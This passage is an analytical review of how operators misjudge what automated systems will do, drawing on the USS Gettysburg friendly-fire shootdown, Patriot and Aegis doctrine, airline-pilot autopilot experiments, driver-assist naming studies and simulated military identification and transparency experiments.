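That night the strike group had carried out its first attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was firing at ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg ran the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the attack. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in its combat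 information centre, the room where the crew operates the ship's sensors and weapons, did not understand when the aircraft would return or by what route.

As the last jets flew back, a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, and the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missiles were fired. A radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. At about the same time, the combat information centre changed shifts. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. When the jets appeared as "unknown", the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

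According to Shukla's timeline, the ship detected the two jets at 11:23 p.m. and announced the first shot a minute later. Three people, including the captain, were involved in the decision. The second shot came 92 seconds after the first, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The ship was about to fire at a third jet when somebody shouted "abort".

The strike group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act unless a superior objects. For the staff on the carrier, Gettysburg was therefore a little like a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because it would fire unless they stopped it. After the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, even though somebody had said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The staff may have understood the arrangement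 but been too confused to intervene.

### What Gettysburg's crew got wrong

The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. This is unusually direct official evidence that operators were wrong about what an automated system was doing. The operators expected the system to label a friendly jet as friendly without further help, but it failed to do so.

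The Gettysburg operators' mistaken belief concerned whether the display would identify a friendly jet, not whether the ship would fire automatically. They presumably knew that the ship would not fire unless somebody acted. The incident therefore counts as a case of mistaken belief about an automatic function, but not as one in which operators were surprised when a weapon fired.

The belief that IFF was working mattered because it affected how an unanswered query would be interpreted. As an invented example, suppose that half of all unidentified contacts are friendly and that hostile ones never answer. If 98% of friendly aircraft answer, a silent contact has about a 2% chance of being friendly. If a fault hides 40% of friendly replies, the chance is about 29%. A captain who wrongly thinks that IFF is working can therefore be far too confident that a silent contact is hostile.

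Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* suggests two more ways the crew may have relied on functions that had failed. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it before the Navy released its findings, using unnamed sources. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target's IFF before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. An officer relying on this safeguard could have taken the system's readiness to fire as further evidence that the target was hostile.

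Eyer also writes that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the software. The operator may have assumed that the captain had received it. Eyer blames software faults that the Navy had not disclosed to the ship. A Navy officer later confirmed an IFF software problem, which also affected other ships, but the stuck report and the operator's assumption come from Eyer's account.

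It is less clear whether the false belief caused the shootdown. The captain was already surprised that strike aircraft had received new defensive tasks, and the crew's belief that everyone had landed could have led to the same decision even if they had distrusted IFF. The investigators found that "multiple data points" had indicated friendly aircraft, and they judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident.

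Still, the false belief probably contributed. Operators who knew that IFF had failed five times in five hours would have had a specific reason to question an "unknown" label. Some of the crew did know, because they had been resetting the equipment. The new watch needed to hear about those failures more than it needed further general training on IFF.

### Comparing the Army and the Navy

About a month before the shootdown, Kahn and colleagues had used Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can make automation bias more or less likely. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training encouraged operators to trust the computer. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased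 towards the human.

The Gettysburg incident partly fits this description, since people made the decision to fire, as the Navy's approach intends. But Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found crew members throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Critics of the Army said something similar about Patriot. A single scale from "system" to "human" is too simple, because the Navy left the firing decision to people but let them depend on automatic identification.

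The accident also suggests that teaching operators to be sceptical may not be enough. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that IFF equipment may well be "functioning improperly". It recommends sending aircraft to investigate a contact that does not answer, but says that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could remember the warning, follow the manual and still fire at a friendly jet whose reply the ship had failed to process.

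Gettysburg's strike group had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, and a Navy official said that sailors had not followed procedures. One could reasonably defend the Navy's doctrine by arguing that Gettysburg didn't follow it. That argument is less persuasive as a defence of the Navy, because the Navy's approach includes whether it gives crews the training that its doctrine assumes.

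Kahn and colleagues included Vincennes and warned that either approach, including the Navy's, could end in disaster, especially under stress. Their broader argument that policy and training shape how people use automation still holds after Gettysburg, and the lack of joint training arguably supports it. The accident counts more heavily against any claim that the Navy's approach protects crews from overreliance.

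The comparison does not strongly support such a claim. It relies mainly on manuals, doctrine and a few accidents, and it gives no accident rate for either service. It counts three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003, but in one of them somebody mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, which is weak evidence about how the battery's own crew used automation. Kahn and colleagues also did not test whether soldiers or sailors could predict what their systems would do.

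### The Minab school strike

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a borderline case because the concern is about targeting software rather than the weapon's own autonomy. Such software can suggest or rank targets, which people then approve. If an officer approved a target wrongly believing that the software had checked it against recent information, the mistake would resemble the one aboard Gettysburg, though the officer could still have known exactly what the weapon would do after launch. An inquiry would have to establish both what the software did and what the officers thought it had done before Minab could be counted as a case of mistaken belief about automation.

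### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators knew that the jets were friendly, which makes the "multiple data points" on Gettysburg easy to recognise. The crew had to pick them out after hours of drone and missile attacks. The investigators may still be right, particularly about the second shot, because the crew had had more chances to notice the mistake by then. Researchers could check by showing the same displays to other crews without telling them what happened. If most of them also fired, the information was probably less clear than it looked afterwards.

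Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much each cause mattered. According to Breaking Defense, the Gettysburg investigation was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy published together. The names of those involved and many of the conclusions are missing. The Aviationist's report on the findings is also confusing, because it says that no mechanical failure contributed to the accident but lists the IFF malfunction and the faulty radar among the causes.

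Some possible cases are never publicly explained. In October 2016, the destroyer Nitze did not detect cruise missiles fired in its area. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute raises the possibility that the crew misunderstood how to configure the radar or that the captain misjudged the threat, but does not establish either. If the crew wrongly expected the radar to find the missiles as it was set, this would be a rare example of operators relying on an automatic function that was not going to act.

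Accident reports also omit the times when nothing went wrong. Gettysburg's log implies nearly 80 IFF failures in the week before the shootdown, though the ship spent part of that week away from the carrier. Other watch teams may have held the same false belief without a friendly jet appearing as "unknown". By late 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, but that figure does not measure how often a crew examined a friendly aircraft and held fire.

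Without such a count, even a large number of accident reports could be misleading, because the reports would look the same whether or not a false belief about automation was associated with extra risk. Suppose inquiries found such a belief in 30% of accidents. If 30% of uneventful watches involved the same belief, it would not be associated with extra risk. If only 3% did, the odds of an accident would be about 14 times as high on a watch with the false belief as on one without it.

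Near misses would be useful evidence, but few become public. Texas Public Radio's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) calls accidental shootdowns rare and gives Vincennes as the last one before Gettysburg, which is wrong unless the count excludes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. After an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, a US official told CNN that near-fratricides had been "common" there, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Investigators suspect friendly fire but have not ruled out hostile fire or mechanical failure. The official attributed the near misses to the difficulty of telling objects apart at close range, which suggests misidentification, but the claim that they were common is unsourced and comes without a count.

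A sailor who has since learned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was broken may honestly misremember having doubted it, or having trusted it completely. Witnesses may also have careers to protect. The Vincennes crew reported that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could tell it was climbing because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its altitude. Aegis does not record what the crew expect it to do next, so investigators cannot check a witness's memory of that in the same way.

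## Experiments and surveys with pilots and drivers

Unlike accident investigators, researchers with a simulator or a test car can ask people what they expect the machine to do before it acts. They have done this mainly with airline pilots, who routinely supervise complicated automation, and with drivers of cars that can steer and brake by themselves.

### What airline pilots expected of the autopilot

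Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type. The other six were finishing their conversion training. Each pilot flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. In quiet moments, without stopping the simulation, the researchers asked what the system would do next or how the pilot would handle a problem. The problems came from an earlier survey of pilots and from the researchers' observations of training.

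Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual situations went much worse.

| Situation | What the aircraft does | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot abandons a take-off at 40 knots by pulling the throttles back | The autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 |
| The pilot sets too steep a climb in a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb | The autopilot changes mode by itself to keep a safe airspeed | 11 of 20 |
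| The pilot selects the automatic approach without first setting a lower altitude | The aircraft stays level | 8 of 20 |
| The pilot presses the approach button again to cancel the approach | The approach continues | 6 of 20 |

Pilots both underestimated and overestimated what the automation would do on its own. On take-off they expected the throttles to stay where they had put them, as a Patriot crew might expect a battery to wait. On the approach they expected the aircraft to start descending by itself, and were surprised when it did not.

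The take-off question also helps separate false rules from lapses. When the researchers asked the 16 pilots whether they would disconnect the autothrottle as well, three realised they had left out a step. They knew the rule but had not applied it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. The other 13 did not understand what the autothrottle does during take-off, although two said they would hold the levers back "just in case".

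Experience helped with things that come up in ordinary flying. All 14 experienced pilots could describe how to program a particular kind of descent to avoid traffic, but only one of the six new pilots could. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, though, and the abandoned take-off was not one of them. With only six new pilots, they could have missed a moderate difference. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots manage with a few familiar methods and so seldom meet the situations that would reveal what they don't know.

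Sarter and Woods deliberately picked areas where pilots had trouble, so these figures do not measure how often pilots are wrong about autopilots in general. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the take-off error runs from about 56% to 94%, though even the lower figure is more than half. The pilots only described how they would abandon the take-off. Had they done it, some might have felt the levers moving and pushed back, but Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who doesn't expect the movement would be ready for it.

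### Looking at the mode display

Even pilots who know the rules have to keep track of which mode is active, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that tested whether they do. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a one-hour trip in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers recorded their eye movements. At three points the researchers made the display show a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight, without changing what the aircraft was doing.

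Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each wrong display, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that a display was wrong.

This result is weaker evidence of false belief than it first appears, because the aircraft kept flying as before, and a pilot who ignored the label and watched the altitude and speed would have correctly predicted what it would do next. The experiment is better evidence that a mode display may fail to correct a pilot who is already mistaken. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* reaches a similar conclusion from this experiment, and adds that people can be aware of information they never looked at directly.

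Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes in a Boeing 737 simulator. According to Sarter, pilots never looked at the display after about 40% of them. They were no more likely to check a change that the automation had made by itself than one they had commanded. In a smaller experiment, Diez and colleagues interrupted the flights of five pilots and tested their recall. The pilots remembered their altitude and speed well, but although they knew that some mode was engaged, they often could not say which.

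Consistent with these findings, Boeing's research found that pilots miss 30–40% of changes on the mode display (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). It also found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan, an error that looking at the display more often would not correct.

### What names and introductions do to drivers

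Airline pilots take courses and pass tests before they fly with passengers, but anyone with a licence can buy a car with partial automation. These systems steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must still watch the road. The first thing many drivers learn about such a system is its name.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver heard the names of two systems, picked at random from five, without the makers' names or any description, and judged which activities would be safe while using them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's name, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Six percent thought it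 would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Because IIHS picked the names at random, the differences must come from the names and what people already associated with them. Autopilot had been in the news after fatal crashes, so its reputation may account for part of the effect. IIHS also asked people what was safe to do, which only indirectly shows what they thought the car would do. Still, the names were a poor guide, because Cadillac's Super Cruise, not Autopilot, was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel.

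Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, came much closer to measuring beliefs about default behaviour. Working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, they recruited 90 people who had never driven a partially automated car. All learned about the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its badges covered. Some received materials that called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Others received materials that called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the important safety information and nothing false, but the DriveAssist pictures showed a driver with her hands near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive pictures showed her smiling with her hands behind her head.

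The participants then predicted whether the system would control the car in 18 situations, and avoid a collision in eight others, "without the driver doing anything". The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of the 18 and in all eight of the others. If the materials had made no difference, about one of the 26 differences would have been significant by chance. Some of this confidence was mistaken, since the car would not slow down for a tollbooth or a lower speed limit.

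Yet 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Their mistake was about what the car would do. An organisation that tests only whether operators know their responsibilities could easily miss this kind of misunderstanding.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the name, because the text, pictures and tone of voice changed with it. No group received neutral materials, so the AutonoDrive version may have raised people's confidence or the DriveAssist version may have lowered it.

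### Whether experience corrects the belief

Singer and Jenness had everyone drive the car for about 35 minutes on a quiet motorway, and then repeated the questions. They had expected the two groups to become more alike, and in one sense they did, because the number of collision situations in which the groups differed significantly fell from eight to three.

But the groups converged because the more cautious drivers became less cautious. Confidence in the DriveAssist group rose significantly in five of the eight collision situations, while the AutonoDrive group did not change significantly in any. Across the 18 control situations, every significant change was also an increase. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed rose from 27% before the drive to 62% afterwards. People seem to have concluded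 that the car could cope with harder roads because nothing had gone wrong on an easy one.

Other false beliefs hardly changed. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system could not detect and respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. The introduction's effect therefore lasted through half an hour of use, but the experiment ended that day, so it is unknown whether the effect would last a month.

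During the drive, the system stopped steering without advance warning when it reached the end of the mapped road. Fifteen drivers took more than four seconds to take the wheel, and some waited until the researcher beside them told them to. Confidence still rose overall, so one failure was not enough to make people cautious in general. The failure may have limited the rise, but there was no comparison group with an uneventful drive to test this.

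Singer and Jenness summarise two longer studies by Beggiato, Krems and colleagues that had more encouraging, though mixed, results. In one, 51 people read an accurate, an incomplete or an incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and then made three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system differed widely at first but became more accurate. However, people who had read an overstated description trusted the system less after each drive and ended up trusting it least.

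In the other study, 15 drivers received training and drove the same route ten times over two months. They did most of their learning in the first five drives, or about three and a half hours. Limits covered in training tended to disappear from the drivers' mental models if the drivers never encountered them on the road.

The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that experience corrects the mistaken beliefs it tests, but people can gradually lose correct beliefs that it doesn't test. This loss matches Javaux's account of how pilots forget exceptions. It also means that people will eventually forget a warning from initial training unless something on the job, or a later exercise, repeats it.

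Evidence from people who have owned such cars for longer is harder to interpret. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 regular users of three systems. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although none of the cars was self-driving. IIHS, in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), presents these figures as a sign of poor understanding and suggests that design and marketing may contribute.

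Some users probably did misunderstand their cars. But a driver can know that the car will miss some hazards and be comfortable with the risk, so the question measures drivers' comfort more than what they expect the car to do. The comparison between systems is also uncertain, because most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. Confusion about lockouts is a smaller finding but more direct evidence of what users believed. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had switched off and would not restart, and some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for this deliberate lockout.

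Explaining the display to drivers helps with some errors but not others. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes, and gave half of them a short introduction to the icons. Most of the volunteers who got no introduction struggled to tell when the car had stopped steering itself. Many of those who got one could tell, but often could not explain why the steering had stopped. Most people in both groups had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The introduction taught volunteers to recognize the car's current state, but not the rules they needed to predict when it would change.

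*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which deals with cars that both drive and advise the driver, leaves open whether experience of one ability gives people accurate expectations of another. It warns that a good conversation after a driving error could restore the driver's acceptance before the driving has improved. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), one participant who recognised that the car could finish a manoeuvre without them felt less responsible for it. This is only one comment, but it suggests that operators who understand a system's autonomy correctly are not necessarily more careful.

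### From cockpits and cars to weapon crews

Pilots resemble weapon crews more closely than drivers do, because they are formally trained professionals who work in teams and follow procedures. Yet 13 of the 20 pilots in the 737 simulator did not know what the throttles would do by default, so training is weak evidence against the concern that some weapon crews hold false rules. Airline pilots also use their automation almost every day, whereas Patriot crews have often moved to other posts before becoming proficient.

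The 737 percentages should not be applied to weapon crews, however, because the researchers picked hard questions and an airliner's autopilot has far more modes than most weapons. A crew with fewer rules to learn should have fewer gaps in its knowledge. Those gaps should still occur in the same place, in rare combinations of settings that operators can avoid for years. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 probably involved such a combination, with an order to ready the launchers given while the system was in automatic mode and had a hostile track.

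A system's name should matter less to weapon crews than to drivers, because crews get a course and a manual, while the drivers in the telephone survey had only the name. The AAA experiment is more relevant to crews because its participants were trained. Their training was true and complete in its essentials, but a difference in emphasis still changed what they predicted. A weapons course that spends most of its time on successful interceptions could have the same effect. The experiment also gives reason for caution about demonstrations. People who had watched a researcher demonstrate the car in person found their training the most useful, but they were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the system handed back control.

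Weapon crews probably differ from drivers most in how much feedback they get. A driver finds out within seconds whether the car will follow a bend, while a weapon crew may never see a real engagement. Mumaw observed that even airline pilots, who were expected to learn much of the automation on the job, got too little feedback to work out its structure and had no teacher on hand. Weapon crews have fewer chances to learn on the job, so their false beliefs will probably last longer than drivers' do, and warnings about limits they haven't encountered will probably fade, as they do for drivers. Instructors can counter this by deliberately setting up rare states, as with the eight-state battery.

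Lack of feedback may also change which mistake is more common. Drivers watch a car handle the road for hours, so they tend to expect it to act when it will not. A battery on a quiet watch does nothing for hours, even in automatic mode, so its crew could learn to expect it to wait. Exercises in which the computer shoots down every simulated missile would encourage the opposite expectation. The driving results therefore cannot predict which mistake a crew will make more often. The pilot results are a safer guide because pilots made both kinds of mistake.

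A second crew member is a much better safeguard against one person's mistake than against a mistake everyone was taught in training. If 10% of operators held a false belief and the army paired them at random, both members would hold it in 1% of crews. If 80% held it, which is the share of pilots who got the take-off question wrong, both would hold it in 64% of crews. Sarter and Woods tested pilots one at a time, so their results do not show how many errors a co-pilot would have caught.

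The same reasoning applies to missed mode changes. In Björklund's experiment, the pilot flying checked 56% of changes and the other pilot 65%. If they had looked independently, about 15% of changes would have been missed by both pilots. The true share is probably higher, because Sarter's review found that the two pilots tend to watch the same instruments during an approach. Weapon crews who divide the displays between them could miss fewer changes, if the person who sees a change tells the others.

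Finally, an enemy can look for circumstances that a crew has not practised, whereas roads do not adapt to drivers. Decoys or jamming may put the weapon into a rare state far more often in a war than in years of exercises. The weapon still follows the same rules, so a crew that knows them can predict what it will do, at least until new software is installed to counter the enemy's tactics. An adaptive enemy mainly makes existing false beliefs more dangerous, because the crew is more likely to encounter the one state in which those beliefs are wrong.

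## Experiments with simulated military tasks

Some researchers have come closer to the work of weapon crews by giving people simulated military tasks, such as spotting camouflaged soldiers, rerouting a convoy or deciding whether to fire. In nearly all of these experiments, a machine gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. The results therefore show a good deal about reliance and something about trust, but very little about whether people know what a weapon will do if they do nothing.

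### Aids for telling friends from enemies

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma. The students had to report whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with or without an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Students who had the aid relied on it too much at a rate of 27% and too little at a rate of 13%. Relying on it too much was the more common mistake at every level of accuracy.

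Which mistake students make more often depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that the two rates are shares of the slides on which each mistake was possible, and that a student sees 200 slides. If the aid is right 90% of the time, it gives bad advice on 20 slides, so the student follows bad advice about 5 times and rejects good advice about 23 times. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the student follows bad advice about 22 times and rejects good advice about 16 times. Some of the errors also had nothing to do with the aid, because a student can miss a camouflaged soldier even when working without one.

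Other aids give a signal that the user has to interpret. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an IFF device that reports "unknown" when a target does not reply. Such a target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four people identified simulated targets with and without the device. The researchers varied its reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

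They measured reliance by how far the device shifted each person's bias, in the signal-detection sense, towards or away from shooting. In an invented example, a soldier should shoot on weaker visual evidence if "unknown" means an enemy 80% of the time than if it means an enemy 67% of the time. For someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who considers both kinds of error equally bad, the ideal threshold moves towards shooting by ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ÷ 2, or 0.69 standard deviations, in the first case and by ln(0.67 ÷ 0.33) ÷ 2, or 0.35, in the second. Participants who knew the device's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

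Wang and colleagues also measured belief, but only about the device's reliability. People who thought it more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief did not correlate with reliance. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Still, the result weighs against inferring what operators believe from what they do.

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson gave 28 soldiers a detector that highlighted people in a virtual environment and was more likely to highlight one identity than another. The detector helped the soldiers find targets regardless of its bias, and those who knew the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Hollands described this line of work in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them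 Where to Shoot*.

They were probably right to do so. If a detector highlights 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and the two are equally common, a highlighted figure has a 60% chance of being an enemy and an unhighlighted one only a 20% chance. The danger is that a soldier may keep using this rule where friends far outnumber enemies, and most highlighted figures would be friendly.

### When a warning does not help

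*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested what happens when an identification aid's information is out of date. In the first experiment, 24 people played an infantry soldier in a first-person simulation. They worked without help, with a rifle-mounted device that lit up blue when aimed at a friendly soldier, or with a handheld map showing where friendly soldiers were. With either aid, they shot more enemies and fewer friendly soldiers than without help, and neither aid was significantly better.

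The second experiment, also with 24 people, used only the map. The map was up to date in the first and last of four blocks of trials. It lagged by ten seconds in the second block, without the participants knowing, and in the third, after the researchers had warned them. Participants hit more than 90% of enemies throughout, but they shot significantly more friends in both lagged blocks, and the warning made no detectable difference.

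In the second block, participants had no reason to doubt that the map was live, just as Gettysburg's new watch had none to doubt its identification equipment. The experiment therefore comes unusually close to testing the effects of a false belief about a machine. Correcting the belief did not restore performance, possibly because the correction was hard to use. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, and a soldier who knows that a dot on the map is out of date still doesn't know where the friendly soldier has gone.

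The order of the blocks allows other explanations. All participants experienced the hidden lag first, so some may have noticed it before the warning, while others may have carried a habit from one block into the next. Bryant and Smith varied what they told participants about the map but did not measure what participants believed.

The warnings that changed behaviour were ones people could use to make a different decision. A soldier who knows how often "unknown" means an enemy can judge how much weight to give it, whereas a soldier who knows that a map is old mostly has a reason to ignore it. Information about a weapon's default behaviour is more like the first kind, because an operator who learns that a battery fires unless stopped also learns when to intervene. This gives some reason to expect that correcting a false belief about autonomy would help, though none of these experiments tried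 it.

Almost all of this work took place on computers, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a live-fire experiment in which twelve soldiers used M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, and using it did not noticeably slow their reactions. Twelve soldiers are too few to rule out a useful effect, and the number of threats missed does not measure what the soldiers thought the aid was doing.

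### Displays that explain the machine

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have also tried to make machines easier to understand by changing what the machines display. Their work follows a model in Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, which adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first level shows the operator the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions, the second adds the reasoning behind those actions, and the third adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its outcome.

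For a weapon, the proposed action usually matters most. If a battery displayed that it would fire in 12 seconds unless somebody stopped it, the crew would know its default behaviour without seeing its reasoning.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model on 45 college students, who monitored a simulated robotic vehicle travelling with an infantry squad. One group of 15 saw only the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. A second group also saw the vehicle's reasoning, represented by zones that would help or hinder it, such as rough ground or areas exposed to shelling. The third group saw all this plus the vehicle's expected state at the end of the route and how certain the information was. The students answered each of eight questions 18 times.

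| Measure | Status only | Status and reasoning | Status, reasoning and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on which resources were in good condition | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Correct on why resources had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust score before the task | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust score after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The large gap in the second row is not evidence of better understanding, because the first group's display did not show the zones that had caused the losses and its members could hardly have known the answer. Boyce and colleagues left that question out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test found a significant difference among the groups, but no single question showed one. Adding projections to the reasoning display did not significantly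 change comprehension, and workload did not differ significantly either.

Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasoning. The difference between the groups' changes in trust was barely significant, and it did not appear on a second scale, on which participants estimated what percentage of the time the robot would behave as desired. With 15 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed smaller benefits or harms.

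Boyce and colleagues had predicted that more information would raise trust. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues, including Boyce, had written that trust should not be expected to rise with transparency, because a display that shows a machine is unreliable should lower it. The earlier position is more convincing. The experiment did not vary the vehicle's reliability, so it is impossible to tell whether the students whose trust rose had become better or worse at judging how reliable it was.

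A more serious limitation for studying beliefs about autonomy is that all eight questions were about the present or the past. One was about how many times the student had stopped to answer questions. None were about what the vehicle would do next, even though one of the displays was meant to help people look ahead. The experiment therefore can't show whether projections help people predict a machine's behaviour.

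The laboratory's experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps direct a convoy, examined reliance more closely. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised three vehicles and decided whether to accept the agent's suggested detours, some of which were wrong. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as complacency.

In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Showing them the agent's reasoning reduced complacency, but adding further information that made the situation ambiguous increased it again. Performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the proposed detour. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

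The effect may have been weaker in the second experiment because people who can compare two routes themselves have less need of an explanation. It is less clear why ambiguity led people to accept more bad advice. Perhaps they relied on the agent to avoid a decision that had become too difficult. Whatever the reasons, designers cannot assume that displaying more information will make operators more careful.

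Wright and colleagues also scored situation awareness, including projection. These scores come closer than anything in the squad-vehicle experiment to measuring how well operators predict the machine's behavior, but, as with SAGAT, projection can also be about the enemy or the road.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on its advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn examined how people's reliance on AI varies with their background in it, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers.

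People with the least background were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Reliance also varied with task difficulty, general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

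If more background in AI causes these changes, a brief introduction to AI could make sceptical recruits overconfident. The survey cannot establish causation, because Horowitz and Kahn could choose which adviser a person saw but not how much that person already knew. People with a strong background in AI probably differ from others in many ways. Their knowledge was also general, so someone could understand how neural networks learn without knowing whether a particular drone will break off its attack when the link fails.

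A later experiment suggests that civilians and military personnel differ on the task of identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect such a difference, so they had argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who do this work. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

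There were plausible reasons to expect either group to rely too much on the algorithm. Cadets learn to value speed and may lack the technical knowledge to spot an AI system's limits, but they also study military technology and responsible decision-making, and expect to use such systems in combat. The cadets turned out to be less likely than the civilians to misjudge the algorithm's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and experience with AI contributed, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

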